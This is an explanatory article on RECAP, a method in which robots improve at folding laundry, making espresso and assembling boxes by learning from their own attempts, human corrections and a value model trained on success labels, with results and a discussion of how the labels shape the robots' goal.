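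The value model learns from the final result of each attempt and doesn't bootstrap, so its training targets always come from a human label. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that other estimators might be better in theory, but they found this one simple and reliable. To stop errors from building up, they retrain both models from the original pretrained versions in each round instead of continuing from the last round.

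Conditioning the policy on the label is a form of policy extraction. The resulting policy is

π_new(a|o) ∝ π(a|o) × [π(a|positive, o) / π(a|o)]^β

where o is the robot's observation and instruction, and π is the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data. Suppose the data contain two grasps equally often, and three-quarters of the positive labels belong to the first. At β = 1, the usual setting, the new policy chooses the first grasp 75% of the time. At β = 2, it does so 90% of the time. Amin and colleagues mostly avoid higher settings, because these can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

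### What the robots gained

Amin and colleagues tested the method on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. They compared the final policy with one that had learned from demonstrations of the task but not from its own attempts. On espresso and the harder laundry task, the final policy more than doubled successful completions per hour and cut the failure rate by about half. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every main task except the harder laundry task, which they measured on button-up shirts.

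Much of the improvement came from speed. If espresso failures fell from 20% to 10%, for example, the success rate would rise by only an eighth, so the rest of the doubling would have to come from faster work. The reward of −1 per step encourages this.

Outside short tests, one robot made espresso for 13 hours, another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and others assembled boxes for use in a factory. These runs show that the policy can cope with some real variation, but the company ran the demonstrations itself and didn't compare the policy with another under the same conditions.

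Some of these results involved human corrections. RECAP labels every correction positive, regardless of the value model's estimate, on the assumption that the operators know what to do. The box task had two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. The robots' output fell after the first round, but by the end of the second it was twice its starting level.

Corrections weren't always necessary. On a simpler laundry task, the robots completed about 50% more items per hour after two rounds without corrections. In another test, the shirt started in a position that often led the earlier policy to fold it with the collar facing down. A fold was labelled a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections, the robots succeeded 97% of the time.

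Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the same data with PPO and with weighted imitation, which did much worse. This supports the finding by Park and colleagues that the choice of policy extraction method matters, but it doesn't show how much the value model contributed, because weighted imitation also used the value model's advantages. A comparison from before the robots practised is more relevant. After learning from task demonstrations, a policy whose general training included advantage labels did better than one trained without them. To isolate the value model's role in the gains from practice, the researchers would also have to train a policy on the same attempts and corrections using only the success labels.

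The collar test shows how closely the robots' goal depends on those labels. People had to decide that the collar mattered and judge every attempt by that standard. If they had accepted any neat fold, a collar facing down would not have lowered a fold's value, and a faster fold that left it that way would have received a higher value.
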